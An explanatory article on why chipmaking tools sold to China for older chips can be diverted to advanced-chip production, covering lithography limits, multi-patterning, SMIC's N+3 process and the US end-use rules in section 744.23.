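# Diversion of chipmaking equipment from older to advanced chips, and why end-use rules are hard to enforce

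## Chip factories, their machines and the export controls on them

Export controls on chipmaking equipment limit which machines a company may sell abroad, to whom and for what purpose. Since 2022 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, home to most of the leading machine-makers, have tightened these controls to hold back China's production of advanced chips, including the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). They still allow a large trade in machines for older chips. Many of those machines can also be used to make advanced chips, so a Chinese factory can lawfully buy one for older chips and later use it for advanced ones without moving it. Diversion is the use of a machine for a purpose, or by a user, that its licence or licence-free sale did not cover.

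### How a fab makes a chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch machine-maker's annual report for 2025, divides the making of one layer into seven steps. A deposition tool lays down a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. Another tool coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes under light. A lithography scanner projects the layer's pattern through a mask, shrinking it on the way to the wafer. Baking and developing fix the pattern in the resist, and an etcher removes the material that the resist leaves bare, usually with reactive gases. For some layers, an implanter fires ions into the silicon to adjust how well it conducts. The fab then strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer.

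A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each has to line up with the others to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Metrology and inspection tools measure the accuracy of this alignment (called overlay), look for defects and send corrections to the scanner. The whole sequence takes months and involves hundreds of operations, though *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) puts the number in the thousands. In each operation, the machine performs a general task, such as cutting or coating, and the fab's masks and settings determine the result.

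### What a node is

The industry sorts its manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, and names each by a length, such as 28 nm, 14 nm or 7 nm. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* traces this length to two actual dimensions that were once about equal: the length of a transistor's gate, which controls the current, and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Each generation shrank both by about 30 percent, and since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.5, about twice as many transistors fitted into the same area.

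In the mid-1990s gate length and half-pitch diverged, and node names stopped matching either. Transistors at the "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates. In 2011 Intel adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up from the silicon like a fin. Intel's "22 nm" node then had 26 nm gates and a half-pitch of 40 nm. The gates of 7 nm transistors are 15 nm long, according to the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Today's "2 nm" class has about 48 nm between one gate and the next, as Tom's Hardware reported from the 2026 roadmap of imec, a Belgian research centre.

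A smaller node number still means a newer and denser process, and regulators use it that way. US rules treat a logic process as advanced if it is 16/14 nm or smaller, or if it uses any non-planar transistor. Intel's 22 nm process would therefore count as advanced because it uses FinFETs, which are non-planar. Memory chips have separate limits. "Mature" usually means 28 nm or larger for logic. A node describes the whole sequence of steps that a fab runs, so a single etcher or inspection system does not have one.

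### The machines and who makes them

A handful of companies supply most of the machines, which the industry calls tools. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, are strong in deposition and etching. KLA, also American, specialises in inspection and metrology. Tokyo Electron of Japan sells the tools that coat and develop resist, along with deposition and etch tools. ASML leads in lithography, where Nikon of Japan is a smaller rival.

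Lithography has the fewest suppliers and the highest prices. ASML alone makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which print the finest layers of the most advanced chips. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use longer wavelengths. Immersion DUV scanners use 193 nm light and sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. DUV machines print most chip layers, including the less critical layers of chips that also need EUV. Multi-patterning builds one fine layer from several coarser exposures or extra deposition and etch steps, so immersion DUV scanners can produce chips at advanced nodes without EUV.

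Average prices follow from the company's 2025 sales. ASML's *Financial performance* records €24.5 billion of system sales, from 48 EUV and 279 other lithography systems. Immersion machines made up 131 of the 279, by the count in Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*, and 42 percent of system revenue, according to Roy (2026), in *ASML's Systems Sales Grow in Double Digits*. Dividing revenue by units gives:

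| Lithography system | Wavelength | Units sold, 2025 | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 48 | about €242 million |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 131 | about €78 million |
| Dry DUV and older types | 193, 248 or 365 nm | 148 | about €12 million |

These figures are rough because the sales include 27 used machines and the revenue shares are rounded. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts the price of an ordinary EUV system at €170–200 million and that of the newest "High-NA" kind at about €350 million. The range for ordinary systems is lower than ASML's sales imply, even after allowing for the four High-NA systems among the 48. Most etch and deposition tools cost far less, generally millions of euros each, but a fab needs many more of them.

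### Why governments restrict one trade and allow the other

Denser chips fit more computing power into each square millimetre, and AI uses a great deal of computing power. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, a think-tank analysis of US rules issued in December 2024, described data centres with as many as 100,000 AI processors, each costing tens of thousands of dollars.

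The US justifies its export controls mainly on military grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses, gave its reasons in the preamble to a 2023 rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. It said that AI running on advanced chips can speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and can be used in electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. It also cited the chips' use in high-tech surveillance and in nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. BIS thought refusing sales only to the Chinese military would not be enough, because Chinese policy deliberately blurs the line between commercial and military programmes.

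Mature chips go into cars, household electronics and industrial equipment, and demand for them keeps very old machines in service. Nearly all of ASML's PAS 5500 scanners, a line that dates from the early 1990s, are still in use. BIS said it wanted to interfere with commercial trade no more than national security required. CSIS also cites an industrial policy motive, which is that continued sales of less advanced technology to China reduce the revenue US companies lose.

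China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's system sales in 2025, or about €8 billion, down from 41 percent in 2024. Tom's Hardware attributes the fall to export rules, though ASML reported that its Chinese DUV business was stronger than it had expected. ASML forecast that China would provide about 20 percent of its total sales, which include servicing, in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

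### Three kinds of control

Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, distinguishes controls by what they depend on: the item, the user or the use.

A list-based control covers items based on their technical specifications. An EUV scanner is on the control list, so selling one to China requires a licence even if the buyer intends to make chips for washing machines. Khan found that US officials had historically approved most licence applications for listed semiconductor goods going to China, but Chinese chipmakers cannot get EUV scanners at all.

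An end-user control depends on who the buyer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations, and exports to them need a licence, which BIS often refuses. In 2018 it listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker, over the alleged theft of trade secrets from its US competitor Micron. Fujian Jinhua had just built a $6 billion plant and was starting up its tools. Staff from Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement, and engineers from KLA, Lam Research and ASML soon followed. Khan suggests that ASML, which is not an American company, may have complied because its scanners had little value without the other firms' tools. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019.

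An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with an item, even if the item is ordinary. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave an example in its response to comments on its 2022 rule. Some basic chipmaking equipment generally needs no licence for China. The end-use rule for advanced chips does not apply if the exporter knows that such a machine will be used only at a facility that makes older chips. But the exporter needs a licence to send an identical machine to a facility that makes advanced chips.

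### The rules since 2020

The restrictions on Chinese fabs began with individual companies and spread to the country as a whole:

- **2020:** The United States restricted SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. By October, Khan counted it among the companies under US controls on military end uses. In December BIS added it to the Entity List.
- **October 2022:** BIS introduced country-wide controls on certain equipment for advanced chips, together with an end-use rule for advanced production. CSIS calls the end-use restrictions the strictest part of the package, because they stopped US firms from knowingly supplying almost any goods or services for that work.
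- **July and September 2023:** Japan and then the Netherlands began to require licences for advanced chipmaking equipment. The US government had negotiated with both to align their controls with its own, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts.
- **October 2023:** BIS added more types of equipment to its list, rewrote the end-use rules and defined "advanced-node integrated circuits".
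- **December 2024:** BIS expanded its controls on "node-agnostic" tools, which serve both older and advanced production, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It also claimed authority over foreign-made equipment containing even one chip produced with US tools. Exports from countries with equivalent controls of their own, such as Japan and the Netherlands, are exempt.
- **2025:** The Netherlands extended its licensing to certain metrology and inspection systems early in the year. In November the European Union adopted some of the Dutch controls, including those on advanced immersion scanners, for all its member states.

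The MATCH Act, now before the US Congress, would tighten the controls further. The Dutch government has rejected it, and IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the act may be delayed until 2027.

### Permission that depends on the future

US rules require a licence to export tools useful only for advanced chips to anywhere in China. Node-agnostic tools, which can make both older and advanced chips, are a much larger group, and BIS restricts them mainly by who uses them and for what. Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm quoted by CSIS, say that most deposition, etch, metrology and cleaning tools for 7 nm and even 5 nm production could plausibly be used on a 28 nm line too. This is an expert judgement, not a count, but a change to the control list supports it. In 2022 BIS listed a type of deposition tool, defined by its ability to lay down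 a thin layer of cobalt. A commenter objected that fabs had long used such tools at mature nodes such as 65 nm. BIS agreed that the entry was too broad and dropped it.

When a tool can be used to make both older and advanced chips, the exporter has to judge at the time of sale what the customer will do with it. The tool may run for decades, and in that time the fab can change its products, its customers or its owner. ASML estimates that about 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

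One commenter on the 2022 rule doubted that the US government could control how equipment was used once it reached China, and warned that a fab might resell part or all of a production line to a maker of military products. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that transfers within China were a concern. It replied that such transfers already needed its authorisation, that equipment makers typically had staff on site, and that certain licences required a Chinese import certificate, which helped officials to identify diversion. Authorisations and certificates cover transfers between parties. If a fab keeps the machine and changes only the chips it makes with it, the on-site staff are the only one of these safeguards with a direct chance of noticing.

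## How machines for older chips can make advanced ones

Multi-patterning lets a fab make finer patterns than its scanner can print in one exposure, so the same scanner can be used for both older and advanced chips. But with multi-patterning, the fab gets fewer wafers from each machine and fewer working chips from each wafer.

### The limit of one exposure

ASML gives the smallest feature a scanner can print as a formula, the Rayleigh criterion. For a row of evenly spaced lines, that feature is half the pitch, which is the distance from one line to the next:

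half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the lens can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process that affects resolution, including how light falls on the mask, as ASML's *Pushing k1 further* explains. It is physically impossible for k1 to go below 0.25.

An immersion DUV scanner uses 193 nm light, and the water under its lens allows a numerical aperture of 1.35. With a k1 of 0.28, slightly above the floor, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm. One exposure can then print lines at a pitch of about 80 nm, compared with about 71 nm at the floor. ASML had come close to this limit by 2008, when it announced an immersion scanner with a resolution of 38 nm, according to Laser Focus World's *Production optical lithography equipment accomplishes the seemingly impossible* (2008). Later immersion models work faster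 and align better, but the same limit keeps them from printing much finer lines in one exposure.

In *The right moves to 10 nanometer and beyond* (2014), Van den Brink, then ASML's president and chief technology officer, listed a half-pitch of 45 nm for the metal wiring of 28 nm logic chips and 32 nm for that of 20 nm chips, equivalent to full pitches of 90 nm and 64 nm. An immersion scanner can print the 28 nm wiring in one exposure but not the 20 nm wiring, so 28 nm is roughly the last node that does not depend on multi-patterning. EUV light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, can print much finer wiring in one exposure. *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts the finest pitch for a single EUV exposure at 26 nm, or 16 nm on the newest High-NA machines.

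### Printing one layer in several exposures

The most direct way past the limit is to divide a layer between two masks. Suppose a chip needs lines every 40 nm. Each mask carries every other line, at a pitch of 80 nm, which the scanner can print. The fab exposes the wafer through the first mask and etches those lines into a hard film on the wafer. It then strips the resist, applies a new coat, exposes the wafer through the second mask with the pattern shifted 40 nm to the side, and etches again, so that the film holds both sets of lines. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch. A third or fourth mask can add more lines, and the method works for bends and corners as well as straight lines.

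The weakness of multiple patterning is overlay, the alignment of one exposure with another. At 28 nm, one exposure prints all the lines in a layer, so a misplaced exposure shifts them together and the gaps between them stay the same. When two exposures print alternate lines, a misalignment changes the gaps. If the lines are 20 nm wide with 20 nm between them, and the second exposure lands 5 nm off, the gaps alternate between 15 and 25 nm. Neighbouring wires may then short-circuit across the narrow gaps. *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019) gives alignment and lost throughput as the main reasons the industry usually keeps the number of patterning steps small.

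### Building lines from sidewalls

Self-aligned double patterning gets two lines from each printed one, with no second exposure to align. Pflüger, Kline and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS*, describe the sequence:

1. A scanner prints a set of lines, for example at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. A deposition tool covers the lines and the trenches between them with an even film, using atomic layer deposition, which builds up material in extremely thin layers.
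3. An etcher cuts straight down. It removes the film from the tops of the lines and the floors of the trenches, but leaves it standing on the sides.
4. A chemically selective etch removes the original lines. Each had two sides, so twice as many lines remain, at a pitch of 40 nm.

For self-aligned quadruple patterning, the fab repeats steps 2 to 4 on the new lines, which halves the pitch again, to 20 nm. Yang and colleagues also give 20 nm as the limit for immersion quadruple patterning. According to Pflüger and colleagues, chipmakers introduced self-aligned double patterning into volume production for the "14 nm" node and the quadruple version for the "10 nm" node.

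The thickness of the deposited film now sets some of the distances between lines, and a deposition tool can control that thickness very closely. But mistakes in the original exposure carry through. If the printed lines are too wide, the final gaps alternate between wide and narrow, a defect called pitchwalk. Pflüger and colleagues studied a wafer with a final pitch of 32 nm, whose makers had deliberately caused this defect by varying the focus and exposure. Their X-ray method measured the pitchwalk with an uncertainty of 0.5 to 2 nm. They warn that small spacing errors can become large depth errors when a fab uses the lines as a mask for etching transistor fins, so the fab needs to catch them early.

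Sidewalls produce long parallel lines, but a circuit needs lines that start and stop, so the fab has to cut them with further exposures, which bring back overlay errors. *Self-Aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement* (2014) shows that if the cutting mask shifts, edges that rest against a sidewall stay in place, while edges defined by the mask move with it. Van den Brink estimated that designing with parallel lines alone would also make a 10 nm chip 15 percent larger.

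### More steps and tighter alignment

In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the scanner exposes the main pattern once, while deposition tools coat the wafer twice and etchers etch it at least four times. The extra deposition and etching make up for the scanner's limits. Yang and colleagues' cost model for a chip's lowest wiring layer has separate terms for masks, exposures, deposition, etching and process control, because each patterning method uses a different mix of them.

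Van den Brink counted how the work would grow from node to node:

| Node and method | Lithography steps | Overlay measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 6 | 7 |
| 20 nm | 8 | 9–11 |
| 10 nm | 23 | 36–40 |
| 7 nm, immersion only | 34 | 59–65 |
| 7 nm, EUV | 9 | 12 |

The figures for 10 nm and 7 nm were forecasts from a company that wanted to sell EUV scanners. They also seem to cover only the most demanding layers, since a complete chip needs far more masks. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* assumed about 60 masks for a 16 nm process at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and 90 to 95 for its 7 nm process, an increase of about half. A comparison cited in Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* counts only masks for sidewall patterning, from the transistors up to the second metal layer. By that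 count, a 7 nm process needs about 19 masks without EUV and about 10 with it. The counts differ in scope, but in all of them most of the growth is in a few very fine layers.

Overlay becomes the limit because a smaller pitch requires more alignments and allows less error in each. Yang and colleagues simulated the lowest metal layer with random errors in exposure, mask position and film thickness. They rejected any result with an edge more than 3 nm out of place in one direction or 0.5 nm (about the width of two silicon atoms) in the other. These thresholds were exploratory, but they give an idea of the scale of the tolerances.

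Immersion scanners also lose accuracy when they move the wafer faster. According to Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*, bubbles form in the water and droplets stay behind on the silicon, which spoils the alignment. The magazine puts the minimum for a commercially viable scanner at around 100 wafers an hour. ASML's best immersion machines exceed 300.

### The price in wafers and working chips

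A rough calculation shows how much output a fab gives up. AnandTech puts the speed of a DUV scanner at 300 wafers an hour for each mask. Using van den Brink's step counts, and assuming for the 28 nm line a yield (the share of chips that work) of 90 percent:

| | 28 nm | 7 nm, immersion only |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per wafer in the finest layers | 6 | 34 |
| Wafers per scanner per hour | 50 | about 9 |
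| Yield | 90% (assumed) | 50% |
| Equivalent of fully working wafers per hour | 45 | about 4.4 |

The 50 percent yield is an estimate for SMIC's 7 nm production in 2023, which CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* attributes to industry sources. TSMC had reached 76 percent at 7 nm in 2017, also without EUV. In this example, a scanner's useful output falls by a factor of ten. The fab would need almost six scanners in place of one to process as many wafers as before. At ASML's average price of about €78 million for an immersion system in 2025, the additional scanners would cost over €360 million, not counting any etchers or deposition tools. Because a 7 nm wafer carries several times as many transistors as a wafer of the older chips, output measured in transistors falls by much less than a factor of ten.

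Other reports suggest that SMIC's yield was below 50 percent. Asia Times, citing the Financial Times, reported that some experts put the yield of SMIC's 7 nm chips at less than a third of TSMC's, and that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for comparable technology. All of these yield figures come from unnamed sources and are old.

Defects spoil a larger share of large chips, and AI processors are large. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the chance that a chip has none drops exponentially as its area grows. If half of the 140 mm² phone chips on a wafer had no defects, the same density of defects would leave only 14 percent of 400 mm² chips and 4 percent of 665 mm² chips without any. Manufacturers can rescue some imperfect chips by switching off the damaged parts, so the usable share is higher. Even so, the Chinese technology company Huawei reduced the logic dies (the pieces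 of silicon that do the computing) in its Ascend AI processors from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm² when it moved to the 950 model. The research group Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, because Huawei expected to depend more on SMIC for the new chip.

Whether multi-patterning costs more than EUV depends on whether one compares single layers or all the layers needed to make the same connections. In 2014 van den Brink estimated that a 10 nm design restricted to parallel lines would cost more than two and a half times as much as a single EUV layer, because it needed two or three layers to make the same connections. Yang and colleagues rank immersion quadruple patterning below EUV in cost, but they compare ways of making a single layer. Chinese fabs cannot buy EUV scanners, so for them the question is whether someone will pay for the lower output. CSIS calculated that buying the entire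 production of a 7 nm fab making 35,000 wafers a month would cost $4.2 billion a year, at the $10,000 per wafer that Apple had paid TSMC. That is modest compared with the $40 billion chip fund that China was preparing at the time.

### Which tools carry over

Many tools can move from a 28 nm line to a 7 nm line unchanged. Machines that clean wafers, coat them with resist or implant ions do not form the pattern, so a finer pitch makes little difference to them. SemiAnalysis lists all of these, and most deposition and etch tools, as suited to both lines. Industry sources told CSIS that fabs sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment between 14 nm and the nodes just below it, a practice the industry calls "capex recycling". That figure is weaker evidence about reuse from 28 nm, because 14 nm fabs already make FinFETs and 28 nm fabs generally do not. Because SMIC was selling 14 nm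 FinFET chips in 2019, CSIS concluded that it owned nearly everything it needed for 7 nm.

Scanners that print coarse patterns can also be used to make advanced chips. Only the lowest layers of a 7 nm chip need multi-patterning. A fab can print each layer of wider wiring above them in a single exposure, as it would on a 28 nm chip.

For the finest layers, the fab needs better versions of some tools that 28 nm lines also use, most clearly immersion scanners. Van den Brink's product roadmap assigned scanners with an overlay of 6.5 to 7 nm to the 28 nm node, below 5 nm to the 20 to 14 nm nodes, below 3.5 nm to the 10 nm node, and 2.5 nm to the 7 nm node. These are a manufacturer's recommendations, and a fab can use a less accurate scanner if it accepts more defective chips. ASML reached 2.5 nm with the NXT:2000i, which has redesigned alignment and levelling sensors, according to Silicon Semiconductor's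 *ASML Announces Holistic Lithography Product Suite for The 7/5 Nanometer Node*. ASML also sold upgrade packages for scanners already in the field. Export rules use overlay as a threshold because it separates better immersion scanners from older ones.

A scanner good enough for advanced chips remains useful at 28 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* describes a new Chinese immersion machine that reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and reaches 7 nm through multi-patterning, as SMIC does with its ASML scanners. A 7 nm line probably also needs better overlay metrology tools, because it makes many more measurements with much less room for error, and better etchers to cut tall, narrow fins. These tools would also remain useful at 28 nm. SemiAnalysis's list is organized by type of tool and doesn't show which models are good enough for advanced chips.

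EUV scanners are the only major type of chipmaking tool with no practical use at mature nodes. They could print 28 nm lines, but each costs about three times as much as an immersion scanner and, according to AnandTech, processes 175 wafers an hour compared with the immersion scanner's 300. The overlap between tools for older and advanced chips has already weakened US export controls. When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it promised to refuse licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Exporters correctly argued that their machines could also make older chips, and BIS often approved the sales. CSIS found that the policy definitely blocked almost nothing except EUV equipment.

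### SMIC's N+3 process

SMIC has taken immersion multi-patterning further than TSMC did at 7 nm. It uses its N+3 process, the third generation of its 7 nm-class technology, to make the Kirin 9030 processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process from measurements of the chip and found that the process is considerably less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

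*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a SemiAnalysis teardown of a Kirin 9030 Pro and, for comparison, a MediaTek Helio G99, a cheaper phone chip that TSMC makes on its N6 process. The team cut thin slices through both chips in two perpendicular directions, one across the fins and one across the gates, and imaged them with a transmission electron microscope. The wiring layers are numbered from the bottom up, starting with M0.

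| Feature | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| M0 pitch | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 38 nm | about 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

N+3 is about 5 percent denser than N6, a TSMC process that uses some EUV and has been in volume production since 2020. To reach that density, SMIC had to pattern several layers more finely than TSMC did. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that SMIC used quadruple patterning for the fins and M0, and double patterning for M1 and M2. TSMC needed no more than double patterning for M0, M2 and M3. SMIC also saved space through design, for instance by placing the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, whereas N6 puts it to one side.

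Ahmad and Wagner had to infer the patterning methods, since finished chips don't show how they were exposed. For the fins, they found that a single printed pattern, with lines at a pitch of 128 nm divided by four, would explain the spacing in both the processor cores and a block of memory. In M0, the wires alternate in width between about 21.5 and 24 nm, which is consistent with two rounds of sidewalls. The pitch alone would not have been enough evidence, because a single EUV exposure could also print lines 32.5 nm apart. They say their images can distinguish double from quadruple patterning but cannot reveal the wavelength of light. The case that SMIC made N+3 without EUV therefore rests partly on its lack of access to EUV machines. Ahmad and Wagner also took only a handful of cuts, and advise treating the smallest dimensions as approximate.

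The same images also show a sign of difficulty, as the M0 trenches narrow towards the bottom much more than those of M1 and M2. The authors attribute the extent of this narrowing mainly to the tight pitch. They could not measure yield, because a chip inside a phone on sale has already passed its tests. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at TechInsights quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, expects "significant yield challenges" from making such fine wiring with DUV. By contrast, TSMC's N6 process uses fewer masks than its earlier 7 nm technology, and TSMC attributes N6's better yield partly to this.

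SMIC's M0 pitch is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's current Panther Lake processors, which use the much newer 18A process. But pitch alone makes SMIC's process look better than it is, because Intel delivers power through the back of the wafer, which frees space for signal wires on the front. Ahmad and Wagner put the density of N+3 at 38 percent below that of Intel's densest 18A designs.

At 32.5 nm, M0 is still well above the 20 nm that quadruple patterning can reach in principle, so SMIC has not reached a physical limit. M2, at 40 nm, is about as small as double patterning allows. Ahmad and Wagner describe a possible successor, N+4, that would shrink M2 to about 35 nm and M1 to perhaps 36 nm, and both would probably need quadruple patterning. They estimate that N+4 could reach 138 million transistors per mm², about the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. Each change is plausible alone, but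 together they would add masks, alignment errors and cost to a process that already has little margin. In 2023 CSIS noted that no major international chipmaker had ever mass-produced 5 nm chips without EUV.

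## What the end-use rules forbid

Section 744.23 of the US Export Administration Regulations lets suppliers ship a basic tool without a licence to a Chinese fab that makes older chips, but not to one that makes advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the section, which dates from October 2022. The bureau's current text, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, dates from early 2025.

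### The elements of section 744.23

A supplier needs a licence when all of these conditions hold:

- The item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations. Goods of US origin are, wherever in the world they stand, and so are some foreign-made goods. The item does not have to be on the control list, so the rule covers screws and tubing as well as scanners.
- It is going to Macau or to a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.
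- Someone will use it to develop or produce integrated circuits. Assembly, packaging and testing do not count as production here, as long as they leave the chip's technology level unchanged.
- The work will take place at a facility that produces advanced-node chips.
- The supplier knows this at the time of shipment.

The fourth condition applies to the whole building, so if a fab runs a 28 nm line and a 14 nm line under one roof, an etcher for the 28 nm line needs a licence too.

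Another paragraph requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that an item will go to a chip fab in China but do not know whether the fab makes advanced chips. This requirement covers only production equipment, materials, software and technology on the electronics part of the control list. Not knowing how an item will be used usually exempts an exporter from an end-use rule, but here it triggers the licence requirement.

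The section also restricts exports that would help Chinese companies build chipmaking equipment. BIS fears that tools made in China would undermine the controls on equivalent foreign tools.

No licence exception overrides the rule for advanced fabs. BIS reviews licence applications for Chinese-owned fabs with a presumption of denial, which applicants can try to rebut. It presumes approval for fabs in China whose owners have their headquarters in the United States or an allied country. If a foreign-made item not covered by the rule would do the same job, BIS decides case by case.

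The rule also applies after delivery, because it covers in-country transfers as well as exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) repeats the definition of a transfer as a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. Moving a tool from a warehouse to the fab that was always going to use it is not a transfer. But if a fab buys an American etcher for 28 nm chips and later uses it for 7 nm chips, the fab must get a licence, even though the etcher has not moved. The American supplier has broken no rule if it did not know of the plan when it shipped the etcher.

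### Which chips count as advanced

The rules cover logic chips made at a node of 16/14 nm or smaller, and any with non-planar transistors, whatever the node is called. One commenter on the 2022 rule objected that "technology node" had no consistent technical meaning, and pointed out that double patterning lets equipment intended for larger features make smaller ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed and tied the term to the "node range" in a 2016 industry roadmap, which gives companies a common reference for node names.

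NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, counts as advanced at 128 layers or more. A commenter saw no security reason to restrict sales to NAND fabs, since NAND is widely available. BIS replied that it had chosen the threshold to separate widely available memory from the memory that concerned it.

BIS has changed the limit for DRAM, the working memory of computers, twice:

| Date of rule | DRAM counts as advanced if it has |
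|---|---|
| October 2022 | a half-pitch of 18 nm or less |
| December 2024 | a cell area below 0.0019 µm², or more than 0.288 gigabits per mm² |
| January 2025 | a cell area below 0.0026 µm², more than 0.20 gigabits per mm², or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

A fab could get around the half-pitch limit by using a more compact cell or stacking chips, which let it fit in more memory while staying above 18 nm. The limit also missed high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI processors. BIS said the December 2024 figures were meant to prevent future workarounds, not to change what the rule already covered. The new cell-area limit of 0.0019 µm² supports this. A DRAM cell in the usual layout covers six times the square of the half-pitch, and 6 × 18² is 1,944 nm², or about 0.0019 µm².

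A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) widened the definition. By the same arithmetic, a cell of 0.0026 µm² corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm. Through-silicon vias are the vertical connections that run through stacked chips, so the last criterion covers memory built for stacking even if its cells are large. Some DRAM fabs may therefore have been reclassified from mature to advanced without changing their products.

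### What the supplier has to know

In the regulations, "knowledge" includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, but the regulations give no number for "high probability". The authorities can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A supplier that expects a mature fab to switch to advanced chips can therefore have knowledge before the switch happens.

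BIS also publishes guidance for exporters on knowing their customers. If nothing about an order is suspicious, the supplier may generally rely on what the customer tells it. If there is a warning sign, which BIS calls a red flag, the supplier has to look into it and resolve it before going ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security added eight red flags in December 2024, most of them about chipmaking tools. They include these situations:

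- A fab that makes mature chips orders a tool designed for advanced ones, which it would not need at its technology level.
- A distributor with no factory orders a tool that the maker normally customises or installs for the final user.
- A customer wants service or an upgrade for a tool that may have needed a licence, and the supplier cannot tell whether anyone obtained one.
- A customer wants service for a tool that a third party altered after export for a more advanced use.
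- A new customer has the same senior managers or lead engineers as a company on the Entity List.
- A new customer asks for a product or service that the supplier designed for a company now on the Entity List.

The rules also cover machines that the customer already has. A general provision of the regulations forbids servicing, installing or upgrading an item while knowing that someone has exported or used it unlawfully. A fab that diverts a tool therefore risks losing the maker's support if the maker finds out.

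The red flags work best when the order does not fit the customer. An ordinary etcher fits a fab that makes 28 nm chips, so the order would raise no red flags even if the fab meant to use the etcher for something else.

### One building or two

BIS treats each building as a separate facility. If a company has an advanced fab and a mature fab on the same site, a supplier may be free to equip the mature fab while needing a licence for every item it sends to the advanced one. This keeps the rule from closing off a company's mature business because of one advanced line, but the supplier has to know which building a tool is for and what goes on inside.

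One of the December 2024 red flags applies when a bridge, tunnel or other connection joins a mature fab to an advanced one. BIS is concerned that chips could pass between the buildings during production. Unless the supplier resolves the flag, section 744.23 treats both buildings as a single facility, and tools for either need a licence. A customer's assurance is not enough to resolve it, and the only way the regulation names is an advisory opinion from BIS confirming that the node in the building in question is not advanced.

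The rule still covers a fab that splits advanced production between separate buildings. BIS noted in 2023 that "production" includes all production stages. On that reading, a building that carries out only some of the steps on an advanced chip is itself an advanced facility, whether or not a bridge connects it to another building. The bridge matters because suppliers can see it, while they usually cannot see which wafers pass through the tools.

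### The control list and overlay limits

The more capable chipmaking tools on the control list now fall into two main groups. The stricter group contains tools made specifically for advanced chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send them anywhere in China, whatever the customer plans to do with them. The looser group contains node-agnostic tools, which can make both older and advanced chips, and BIS controls them according to who will use them and for what. In December 2024 BIS moved seven types of equipment, including certain etching, annealing and cleaning tools, from the stricter group to the looser one because fabs already used them for mature chips. It also added new types to both groups.

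The looser group includes many of the tools that multi-patterning depends on, such as deposition tools for the carbon films that serve as etching masks, inspection systems that find defects of 21 nm or smaller, and certain metrology tools that measure overlay to better than 0.5 nm. BIS said it listed these metrology tools because accurate overlay lets older lithography machines make advanced chips.

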